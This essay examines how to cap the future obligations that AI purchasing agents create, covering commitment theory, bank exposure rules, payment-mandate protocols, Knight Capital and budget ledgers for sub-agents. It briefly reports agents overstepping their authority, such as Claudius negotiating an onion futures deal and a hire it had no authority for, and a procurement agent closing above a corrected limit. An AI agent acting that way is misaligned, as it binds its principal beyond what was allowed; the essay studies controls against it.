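# Limiting AI agents by the future obligations they create

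## What a commitment is, and what a limit on single actions leaves out

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to software tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending documents, making payments, booking services and placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who is bound by the commitments it makes. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), such programs are appealing because an agent with authority to act can do work that an agent limited to suggestions leaves to its user. The risk grows with the authority. One way to contain it is a per-action limit, a cap such as "no payment above $5,000" that software checks against one action at a time, with no record of earlier ones.

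An action is any step that takes effect outside the agent, such as signing a contract or making a bank transfer. Many actions are over once they have happened, but some create a commitment, which is anything an agent does now that gives someone else, or a running process, a later claim on the principal. The principal's exposure is the amount it could still have to pay or lose on its open commitments. A large exposure is not necessarily a bad bargain. A three-year subscription may be worth its price, but the principal still has to make three years of payments.

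The law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi note, though the people or companies behind it may remain liable. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Some days into the negotiation, somebody notices that the figure should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the company cannot reverse the deal on its own, and its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

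### One morning's contracts

Take a company whose purchasing agent has a limit of $5,000 per payment. In one morning the agent signs four contracts:

- (A) a non-cancellable 36-month subscription at $900 a month;
- (B) a retainer under which a contractor may bill up to $40,000, and which the company may cancel at any time without notice;
- (C) a $50,000 performance guarantee to a customer, which the company must pay if its own work falls short;
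- (D) an order for 10,000 units, for delivery in 90 days at the market price on that day. The price now is $2 a unit.

Only the first month of the subscription, $900, leaves the account that day. This is well below $5,000, so the limit is never triggered. But the company still owes $31,500 on the subscription, the contractor may bill $40,000, the customer may claim $50,000, and the units would cost $20,000 at today's price. These add up to $141,500 if the contractor and customer claim the full amounts and the unit price doesn't change.

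The limit does not do much better in the months that follow. The remaining 35 subscription payments pass it one at a time. The contractor can send ten invoices of $4,000, and each passes too. The limit would stop the agent from paying the customer's claim and the invoice for the units, because they would exceed $5,000. But the company would still owe the money, so blocking payment at that stage would only make it late or breach the contract.

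### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists who study systems of several interacting agents defined commitments formally long before language models could make them. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) defined a commitment as a relation between four things: a debtor, who is bound; a creditor, to whom the debtor is bound; a condition that the debtor must bring about; and the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between the two. Later versions added a trigger and a deadline. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with six parts, written ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The debtor x owes the creditor y an action α as soon as the trigger φ is true. The debtor must perform the action within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the debt early.

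In the four contracts the debtor is always the company. The other parts differ:

| | Creditor | Condition | Promised action | Window | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subscription provider | None | Pay $900 | Every month for 36 months | Only the provider |
| B | Contractor | Contractor works and bills | Pay the bills, up to $40,000 in all | Until the company cancels | The company, at any time |
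| C | Customer | Company's work falls short | Pay up to $50,000 | Term of the guarantee | Only the customer |
| D | Supplier | Supplier delivers 10,000 units | Pay that day's market price | On delivery, in 90 days | Only the supplier |

Tang and colleagues treat the agent itself as the debtor, because they study promises that a chatbot makes in its own name, such as "I will remind you tomorrow." They also cite a standard result in the field that one agent cannot directly commit another. The purchasing agent can bind the company only because the company had already authorized it to sign.

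Singh held that the terms for revoking a commitment, shown in the last column, matter as much as the terms for satisfying it, and he distinguished several ways a commitment can end. The debtor *discharges* a commitment by doing what it promised. The debtor *cancels* it by withdrawing, as far as the terms allow. Only the creditor, or the group whose norms apply, can *release* the debtor. In an earlier version of the theory, every commitment had a cancellation clause that was either false, which made the commitment irrevocable, or true, which let the debtor drop it at will. The subscription and the retainer are at these two extremes. A creditor can also assign its claim to somebody else, if it has the authority, and then the company owes the same money to a party its agent never dealt with.

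A cancellation notice is not always a release, though it is easy to mistake for one. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) places agents in a busy workplace chat where a cancellation appears after they have made a promise. In some episodes, the creditor will say they still want the thing done if the agent asks. An agent or ledger that removes a commitment on the word of someone without the authority to release it understates what the principal owes.

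A commitment also has a life cycle, which shows the trouble with payment limits most clearly. In *Cupid*, a language for specifying commitments (Chopra and Singh, 2015), a commitment is first *created*. It is *detached* when its condition comes true, meaning that the debtor now owes the action unconditionally. It ends as *discharged* if the debtor performs the action, as *violated* if the debtor owed the action and will never perform it, or as *expired* if the condition can no longer come true. The guarantee is created this morning. It becomes detached only if the company's work falls short, and otherwise it expires. Exposure begins at creation, but a payment limit checks at discharge, when the money goes out, which is up to three years too late for the subscription.

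Chopra and Singh also describe standing commitments, in which one statement creates a series of obligations. Their merchant issues a single quote, and every order that a customer places and pays for under it, within ten days and at no less than 90% of the price, creates a new duty to ship within five days of payment. The retainer works similarly, since the agent signs once and each piece of work the contractor bills adds a debt until the total reaches $40,000.

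Counting commitments also requires deciding when each one begins and ends. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses nine statuses for this. A request binds nobody until the other side accepts the same version of the proposal. A report that the work is finished does not discharge the commitment until the party that delegated the work has verified the evidence.

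### Four kinds of claim

The contracts differ in what anyone can know about the amount on the day of signing.

The amounts and dates of a *fixed future payment*, such as the subscription, are known, so nothing needs estimating. A control fails to count the money only if it takes no account of future payments.

With a *claim that the other side may or may not call*, the contract sets a maximum but not how much of it will fall due. The retainer and the guarantee are both claims of this kind. Under the retainer, the contractor decides how much to bill, and the company can stop new work at any time if someone is watching. The amount due under the guarantee depends on how the company's own work turns out, and the company cannot withdraw from it.

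With an *amount that depends on a later price*, by contrast, payment is close to certain but its size is unknown. The 10,000 units cost $30,000 if the price rises to $3 and $50,000 if it rises to $5, and the contract sets no maximum.

Last, there are *obligations with no money value*. For example, an agent may start a computing job that runs until someone stops it, give an outside account permission to read the company's files, or tell a customer that a colleague will call back tomorrow. The definition of a commitment includes processes because of cases like the running job, where there may be no creditor in Singh's sense who could claim or release anything. The agent may also have no means of keeping its promises to customers, a problem Tang and colleagues built tests for. All these obligations can end up costing money, but no contract specifies the amount. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi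 and Bindschaedler, 2026) allows for this by measuring a loss as a list of separate quantities (money, lost data, availability, legal exposure) where no common unit exists.

### Controls on payments and controls on promises

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides a small real example. In this experiment, the AI company let a version of its model Claude, called Claudius, run a shop in its offices. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. An engineer then asked whether it would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius and the second AI agent that served as its manager were ready to go ahead. The manager's draft terms covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose and receiving it if the price fell. A staff member who knew that a 1958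 US law bans onion futures stopped the contract. Claudius also began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee it wanted as a security officer, until someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

The sums were trivial, and the staff were enjoying themselves. But the human check came at the point of payment, and neither the onion contract nor the job offer required a payment that day. The onion contract was also an awkward kind of commitment because it depended on price.

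One fix is to limit the agent's total spending as well as each transaction. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, runs eight checks on each request. The first checks the amount of the single transaction. The last adds that amount to the agent's daily, weekly and monthly totals, including sums already reserved for other requests, and rejects the request if any total would exceed its limit. This catches a long run of small payments. Whether it would catch the four contracts depends on the amount someone enters when the agent signs. If they enter $900 for the subscription and nothing for the guarantee, the totals stay low and the contracts pass every check.

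When a principal runs many agents, remembering each one's actions is not enough either. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, working for a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A price alert then gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every purchase passed its individual check, but the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. That factor depends on the simulation's assumptions about order sizes and recoveries, and with only ten agents the same checks were safe. The more general problem is that nothing in the system added up the purchases.

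### The same problem in banking

Banks met this problem decades ago. A bank that promises a customer a credit line may lend nothing on the day it signs, and a derivative, a contract whose value follows an interest rate, an exchange rate or some other price, can cost little at the start and a great deal later. In *The Management of Banks' Off-Balance-Sheet Exposures* (1986), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel committee of bank supervisors, described a commitment as something that creates no immediate credit exposure but may well do so in future. The BIS warned that banks could become over-exposed to a single customer "perhaps without realising it". Its categories fit the purchasing agent's morning commitments fairly well: promises that the other side is certain to draw in full, promises that it may draw at its discretion, credit lines that the bank can withdraw,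 and market-linked contracts whose potential loss nobody can forecast accurately. Unused loan commitments at insured US banks rose from $547 billion in early 1986 to $11.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, not adjusted for inflation, according to the *Balance Sheet* (2026) series from the FDIC, the agency that insures American deposits. For derivatives traded directly between two parties, *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), from the industry's trade association, ISDA, gives a face amount of $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025 and a gross market value of $22.8 trillion, or 2.7% of the face amount, so the effect of a cap depends heavily on which figure it limits. Regulators settled on conversion factors, which treat a percentage of an undrawn promise as if the bank had already lent it, and on potential future exposure, an estimate of how far a contract's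 exposure could grow. The analogy is imperfect in a way that matters later, because a bank's credit exposure is what it loses if the other side fails to pay, whereas the agent's principal is the one who has to pay.

### Five answers

There are five main views on what the company should do about its purchasing agent. The first is to keep limits on single actions and have a person approve anything that exceeds them. The second is to set an exposure budget, which caps the sum of all open commitments, and count each commitment at its full amount. In a travel contract by Ciliberto and colleagues, for example, a €900 hotel booking uses up €900 of a €2,000 budget at the moment of booking. The third is to keep the budget but count each commitment at an estimate of what it could cost. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after cancellation and recovery.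 The fourth is to hold reserves or buy insurance so that money is available when a claim arrives. The fifth is to remove the agent's ability to sign contracts, give guarantees or grant permissions.

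## The case for limits on single actions and human approval

Enforcing a limit on single actions means comparing two known numbers, the amount of the proposed action and the cap, so nobody has to forecast how much a contractor will bill or what a unit will cost in 90 days. An auditor can confirm from the log that the software refused every payment above $5,000, and the agent can't change the result by arguing. Rate limits ("no more than ten orders a day") and approval thresholds, above which a person has to agree, have the same advantages. An exposure budget, by contrast, requires someone to estimate the amount of each open commitment, and if an estimate is too low, the budget looks safe when it isn't.

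The payment cap did not block the purchasing agent's four contracts, but a defender of this view can answer that the company was checking the wrong action. It could also check actions such as signing a contract or emailing a guarantee to a customer. The company could let its agent search, compare and draft freely, but require a person's consent before it sends anything that makes a promise. All four contracts would then have waited for approval, and someone would have read "36 months, non-cancellable" before the company owed anything.

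### How a payment mandate works

Payment companies are already building controls of this kind. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allows an agent to pay. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away, on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Adoption was still limited to early pilots in late July, according to Lumar's *AP2*, a vendor's guide to the protocol.

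AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires everyone else in a transaction to treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code with no language model. A credential provider supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. An *open* mandate sets limits for future purchases, while a *closed* mandate authorises one finalised purchase.

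A user who is present sees the final cart and total and signs the closed mandates directly. For a user who is away, AP2's *Flow Examples* give a longer sequence:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the limits for its task. The user reads and signs them on the trusted surface. They include the agent's cryptographic key, so that another program can't use them.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
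3. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key.
4. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a token, which stands in for the card details.
5. The merchant checks the cart against the user's limits on what the agent may buy. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.
6. The processor and the merchant send back signed receipts.

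If the merchant or credential provider cannot resolve a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one named merchant for one hour, and the agent signs for $199 thirteen seconds later. The closed mandate records the payee, the amount, the card and a code computed from the contents of the cart. An investigator can use this record and the receipts to reconstruct what the user allowed and what each company saw. But Luitel (2026) notes in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that AP2 leaves open who bears a loss and how long companies must keep the evidence.

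An open payment mandate can limit the amount of each payment, the payees, the dates and how often the agent may pay. It can also set a budget for all payments under the mandate, tracked as a running total much like AESP's. Only payments count towards the budget, so the purchasing agent's subscription would use up just $900 of it on the day of signing. If the company let the mandate expire, the agent could not pay the later instalments, but the company would still owe them.

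The large consumer wallets are stricter for now. OpenAI's wallet requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card details from the agent (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle (*OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026). Google's assistant Gemini can pay in the United States through Visa and Mastercard tokens (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026), and Newsroom America mentions spending caps on Gemini's purchases. Users can look through those purchases on a new page in Google Wallet (Rao and AssembleDebug,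 *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, 2026).

At least one payments vendor, Dakota, also counts payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet made. Anyone who adds a payee to an agent's list must set an agent-wide ceiling too, because otherwise, according to Dakota's documentation, each new payee would bring a new budget. Counting scheduled payments is closer to counting commitments, but each payment counts only against the budget for the period in which it is due. Under a cap of $5,000 a month, an agent could sign five of the $900 subscriptions, which would use $4,500 of the cap every month and bind the company to $162,000 over three years.

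### Act, ask or stop

Requiring approval for every action would slow an agent down. Institutions usually approve rules in advance and let their staff act within them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents, called a *delegation envelope*. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and either refers the matter to a person or does nothing outside it.

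An action is within the agent's limits if it fits the task, is based on admissible evidence, follows a permitted procedure and falls within the agent's authority. For example, suppose an agent has to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone only on domestic flights in the same cabin that cost at most $200 extra. Within those limits, it can put a hold on a fare and draft a message. It asks about a fare increase close to the cap, and it may not change an international itinerary without approval.

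Software often has to judge from ordinary language whether an action passes the tests, and it can be wrong. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the required confidence depend on the stakes. The agent may take an action *a* only if

Pr(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is a score for the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. A company might, for illustration, accept 95% confidence for a refundable hotel room and demand 99.9% for a performance guarantee.

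Scoring severity requires some of the forecasting that limits on single actions were supposed to avoid. To score the guarantee as more severe than a $900 payment, someone has to foresee that it could cost $50,000. The contract's maximum provides that figure, but the order for 10,000 units has no maximum. Errors also add up, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with exactly 99% confidence that it is authorized, will overstep its authority ten times on average, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

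Armesto and Kolb concede that steps which are permissible one at a time can be impermissible together. An institution may allow someone to draft a payment instruction and to approve payments, but not to do both in one workflow. A sequence of actions therefore has to satisfy a condition beyond those on each step, and they list cumulative risk among the things this condition should cover. They don't say how to measure cumulative risk, and their paper is a conceptual framework with no trial of a deployed system. A complete envelope would seem to need something like an exposure budget.

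### Errors that commerce already absorbs

The limits may not have to be very good, because other people's systems will catch many of the mistakes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) makes this argument about online shopping. In its example, a historian named Marla asks her agent to acquire references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, a price taken from a real 2011 Amazon listing for a book about flies, and tries to buy it. The purchase exceeds Marla's credit limit, so the card company declines it and the agent reports that it failed.

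Smaller mistakes would get through, but Marla has ways to undo them. If her agent buys a $399 record player, a bank alert for transactions over $250 gives her a chance to stop the payment, and she can contest it later through a chargeback, in which the card system reverses the charge. Sellers take returns, and some marketplaces offer their own guarantees. Desai and Riedl add that developers have an incentive to prevent such mistakes, because sellers and banks can refuse to deal with a company whose agents cause too many returns and chargebacks.

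This is fairly convincing for a consumer with a credit card, but much less so for the purchasing agent's contracts. A credit limit caps Marla's total outstanding balance, so the control that stopped the $24 million book was itself an aggregate limit. It also works only on charges to the card. The performance guarantee and the order for delivery in 90 days produce no charge on the day of signing, so a bank has nothing to decline. A chargeback on the subscription might recover $900 but leave the company in breach of a contract with years left to run.

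Existing protections don't clearly cover even some card purchases. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday that books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Dispute procedures may offer a remedy, but in Wagman's view they don't clearly establish who should bear the loss when the agent's judgment was at fault.

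### Asking before a deal becomes hard to undo

Wagman expects that companies will soon stop requiring approval for every purchase, and thinks they should, because a program that needs it is "a faster checkout button, not an agent." She proposes that users write their conditions for approval, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", into the mandate in a form that merchants and payment providers can verify. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard proposed in September 2026, has a similar aim. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), it records the terms that a merchant offered and the agent accepted, and halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

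A rule about irreversible terms would have caught the subscription, even though its first payment was far too small to trigger a cap. The rule would allow the $40,000 retainer because it can be cancelled, but that is sensible only if someone is checking the contractor's bills.

A cancellation period lets the agent commit first and then gives a person a fixed time to withdraw. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, with exceptions such as hotel bookings for fixed dates. A company buying for its business isn't a consumer, so its agent would have to negotiate a similar right with each seller. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent instead puts a hold on a fare and releases it if approval doesn't come. This is safer because a hold costs the company nothing if nobody reviews the deal, whereas the company would be bound once a cancellation period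 ended.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Luitel, it defines a "custodial user agent" as one with limited, revocable authority, and generally requires such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Revoking an agent's authority prevents new commitments but does not by itself cancel existing ones.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

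Stock markets had to deal with automated commitments long before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in detail in its October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. An old piece of code in the router used a counter to track the shares traded and stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using this code in 2003, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server set off the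 old code. Because the counter had been moved, the code kept sending small orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would not have stopped them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stock.

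Knight's staff were in a position to notice the error. An internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning it before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff could see positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding it didn't stop them. At one point staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

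The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to check for duplicate orders and for orders with an erroneous price or size. It also requires them to block orders that would push total exposure past pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker itself. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that brokers should measure exposure by orders entered rather than trades executed, because exposure can build up quickly. The equivalent for a purchasing agent is to count a contract when the agent signs it rather than when the money leaves the account.

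Knight's router was a simple program with a fault, and it traded far faster than any agent negotiating contracts will. The case is not evidence of how often slower agents would accumulate dangerous totals, but it shows that a check on each order can work as designed while the total grows out of control. The same thing happened with the fifty simulated purchasing agents.

### Approve the contract, not the payment

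A defender of human approval can reply that purchasing is slower than trading. Nobody could have approved four million trades, but a purchasing agent may sign only a few contracts a day, and a person can read each one. On this view, the company should approve each contract once, with its full term and maximum cost shown, and then let the payments under it go through.

AP2 could support part of this. It lets anyone define a new kind of limit by specifying its type, its data format and a procedure for checking it. Someone could define a limit on the total payable over the life of a contract, or on the longest period without a right to cancel, and the merchant would check it before completing the sale. This works only for purchases that go through a checkout. A guarantee sent by email doesn't go through a merchant or a credential provider, so the company would have to inspect its own outgoing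 messages.

The number of approvals is a harder problem. If a company runs fifty agents and each signs four contracts in a morning, somebody has to read 200 contracts, which takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. A tired reviewer can also click "approve" without reading, and the log will show the same valid consent as it would for a careful review.

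Most companies would therefore require approval only above some threshold, which lets small commitments accumulate. With a threshold of T dollars per contract, an agent that signs *n* contracts can commit the company to almost *n* × T dollars without asking anyone. A threshold of $5,000 on total contract value would have stopped all four of the morning's contracts. But it would allow thirty contracts worth $4,900 each, for a total of $147,000, slightly more than the $141,500 that the company still faced after that morning. An agent could sign that many without trying to evade the threshold, because a project may need thirty small suppliers.

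Adding a rate limit slows the buildup of commitments. If the agent can sign at most ten contracts a day without approval, each worth less than $500, its new commitments stay below $5,000 a day. But if each contract runs for a year, the open total could approach $1.25 million after 250 working days. To cap that total, the company has to know how much it could still owe on each open contract.

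## The case for counting every open commitment at its full amount

Many contracts state the most they can cost. If commitments count in full, an agent's exposure budget falls by that maximum when the agent signs, and recovers only when there is proof that the obligation has ended. An agent with a $100,000 budget that gives a customer a $50,000 guarantee would have $50,000 left for everything else, however unlikely the customer is to claim.

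### How the US government limits promises

Congress funds federal agencies through appropriations, laws that let an agency spend up to a set amount for a given purpose. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official may not "make or authorize an expenditure or obligation exceeding an amount available" in an appropriation. Because the ban covers obligations as well as expenditures, an official can break the law by signing a contract, before any money leaves the Treasury. The Act also bans most promises to pay money that Congress has not yet appropriated, according to *Antideficiency Act*, a short guide from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

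GAO's opinion *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2018) applies the Act to office leases. The commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, had agreed in three cities to pay a share of its landlord's property taxes, however high, and to compensate the landlord for certain losses. In Kansas City it had agreed to pay a share of the building's operating costs, up to 5% of its base rent each year. GAO found that the uncapped clauses broke the law, because a fixed appropriation cannot cover an unlimited amount. The capped clause was lawful if the commission had enough money available to cover the cap, but the commission should have recorded the whole cap as an obligation when it signed and adjusted the figure as the actual costs became known.

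Under GAO's test, an agency that does not control the final amount of a commitment must record the maximum. In the opinion, GAO cites the agency behind AmeriCorps, a national service programme, which did not do this. It promised education benefits to participants who completed their service, but recorded the cost only when it paid. In 2002 it projected that more participants than expected would finish, and it did not have enough budget authority left to pay their benefits. GAO concluded that the agency should have recorded the full benefits when it signed each grant, because from then on the participants' choices determined the cost.

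GAO's earlier decisions were less strict. In 1963 it decided that the federal aviation agency could not record anything for the possible loss of a rented aircraft, because the loss was uncertain. In 1995 it let the Air Force record a missile contract at its target price of $231.7 million, although the government might have had to pay up to $261.9 million. The 2018 opinion overturned decisions of both kinds. Agencies still do not record uncertain claims that nobody has agreed to pay, such as a pending lawsuit.

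An unlimited promise is unacceptable even when a loss is unlikely. GAO's *U.S. Park Police Indemnification Agreement* (1991) concerns local police forces that wanted protection from claims when their officers helped in national parks. The government's lawyer knew of no such claim in the past, but GAO still objected because nobody could know at signing whether the available money would be enough.

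In 2018 GAO ruled out all clauses that limit an agency's promise to whatever money it has left when a loss occurs. GAO had recommended such a clause in 1982, but later agreed with critics that it gave the contractor an illusory promise, since the money might already be gone. The clause is also dangerous for the agency, because one large claim could use up its funds for the rest of the year. To count such a promise in full, an agency would have to record its whole appropriation, which would leave no money for anything else.

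The closest precedent for a software agent is the Department of Justice's *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012), which concludes that an employee with authority to sign contracts violates the Act by accepting online terms that contain an unlimited indemnity. Accepting such terms can therefore be unlawful because of what it might cost later, even if it costs nothing at the time. A purchasing agent that opens accounts with suppliers could easily accept terms like these.

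The rule has exceptions. Congress can authorise an unlimited liability, as it has for some claims against users of NASA's space vehicles. In 1980 GAO let the government buy electricity from utilities that insisted on an indemnity, because the risk was remote and no other supplier existed. It has since declined to extend that decision. A company could copy the first exception by letting its agent make an unlimited promise only with explicit approval.

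A company has less protection than the government against promises its agent wasn't allowed to make. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical manufacturers argued that the government had implicitly agreed to cover their losses from lawsuits over Agent Orange. The Supreme Court rejected this, partly because a contracting officer would have known that the Act forbade such a promise. A supplier usually knows nothing about an agent's private budget, so a company can't count on the same defence, and its software has to block an over-budget commitment before the agent signs it.

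### Dividing one budget among several agents

In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days and produced a $47,000 bill for their use of language models. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use this incident to argue that every agent should work under a written specification of its task, tools, time and resources. An agent that delegates work must also divide its own budget among its sub-agents, so that

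Σ R_i ≤ R_parent,

where R_i is the budget of sub-agent i. The rule applies separately to each resource, such as money, model tokens or web searches. An agent with $100,000 might give three sub-agents $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000 and keep $10,000 in reserve. If the first finishes after using $25,000, the other $15,000 goes back into a shared pool.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on fifty research topics with a team of three agents, and the allocations never summed to more than the total. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software checks only between calls to the language model, and a call's token use is known only when it ends. An overshoot of 16,000 tokens costs little. But checking after an agent signs a contract would be too late, so the software has to set the money aside first.

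Setting aside the full amount of each commitment is harder when several agents draw on the same budget at once. If two sub-agents both read that $50 remains, each can spend $50. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogues 63 confirmed overruns in 21 software frameworks for agents, and links eleven incidents in the catalogue to this kind of race condition. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that independent projects keep making these mistakes, but not how common they are.

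Khan's remedy is to make the budget an object that a program can move or split but not copy. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Once a parent agent has handed a budget to a sub-agent, the program won't compile if the parent's code tries to spend it. In a test of delegation, a careless Python version overspent in all 30 runs, while a Python counter with proper locking never did. With a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as the Rust version. The Rust version's advantage is that a programmer who forgets the lock finds out before the agents run, though it doesn't cap spending more tightly than careful code does.

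Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, limits what passes down a chain of delegation, from the user to an agent to its sub-agents. Each chain has six ceilings, which can stay the same or fall at each step but never rise:

- the number of times agents may delegate the task onward;
- the total "blast radius", which adds up scores between 0 and 1 for the damage possible through each resource;
- the number of irreversible effects;
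- the sensitivity of the data;
- the combination of actions across different domains;
- the cost of computing.

Muruaga proves that the resources a sub-agent can affect are always a subset of those its parent can affect. The proof requires each sub-agent to inherit the record of what its parent has already used. Suppose a parent has used 0.5 of a blast-radius ceiling of 0.8, which leaves 0.3. A sub-agent with the same ceiling and a counter that started at zero could do more damage than its parent still could.

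The theorem covers one chain at a time. Two sub-agents of the same parent could each stay within their own ceiling but together exceed the parent's, unless they share a running total or the parent splits its budget as Ye and Tan require.

### How a refund lets a third payment through

A correctly divided budget can still fail when a message gets lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that is allowed to make two payments and assigns one to each of two agents, A and B. A controller, the software that supervises the agents, refunds a payment if no reply arrives in time.

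| Event | Payments left in the budget | Payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator divides the budget | A has 1, B has 1 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | A has 1 | 1 |
| A requests its payment, and the reply gets lost | None | 1 |
| The controller assumes A has failed and refunds its payment, which goes to B | B has 1 | 1 |
| B makes a second payment | None | 2 |
| A's original payment completes late | None | 3 |

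Each step seemed reasonable given the information available to the software that took it, and the allocations never exceeded two. A longer timeout would not solve the problem, because the controller cannot distinguish a failed request from one whose reply is late, however long it waits.

The solution is to keep the budget locked until there is evidence of the outcome. Zhu and Wang do this in five steps:

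1. The software works out the most an action can cost and reserves that amount.
2. Before sending the request, it moves the reservation into quarantine and signs a permit for that exact action.
3. A gateway, which must be the only route to the outside service, checks the permit and accepts the action at most once.
4. A signed receipt settles the reservation. If an action with a maximum of $100 cost $80, the other $20 becomes available again.
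5. If no receipt arrives, the software asks the gateway what happened. The gateway may certify that nothing happened only if it never accepted the request and has blocked itself from accepting it later. The whole reservation then becomes available. Without a receipt or a certificate, the money stays in quarantine, or an administrator writes it off.

In the example, A's payment would have stayed in quarantine after the lost reply, and B would have had nothing to spend. At every moment, the following ledger equation holds:

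Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued.

*Available* budget is free to use. Budget *in transit* is on its way to another agent that has not yet accepted it. *Reserved* budget covers an action that the software has not sent. *Quarantined* budget covers an action that may have taken effect. *Committed* budget has been used for a confirmed action, and *forfeited* budget is budget that an administrator has written off. After A's lost reply, the equation is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

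Reserved and quarantined budget need separate entries because the software can crash. If it crashes before it makes a request ready to send, it can confirm from its own records that nothing happened and safely release the money. After that point, it can find out whether anything happened only from the gateway.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar design. The software reserves authority before it contacts an outside service. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the software records it as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the request.

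### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

Zhu and Wang prove that the ledger equation holds after every step, including a crash. They assume that nobody can forge a budget, that each update to the records happens completely or not at all, and that the software issues each budget once and never reverses a recorded decision.

This alone says nothing about the outside world, since a ledger can balance perfectly while an agent pays by some other route. A second theorem limits the real charges:

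actual cost of settled actions + maximum cost of uncertain actions ≤ Issued.

It needs stronger assumptions. The software must identify each action correctly, and the gateway must be able to stop an action from costing more than its stated maximum. Receipts must be truthful and complete, and the agent must be unable to bypass the gateway. To apply the theorem to a real program, a company would also have to show that each operation in the program matches a step in the mathematical model.

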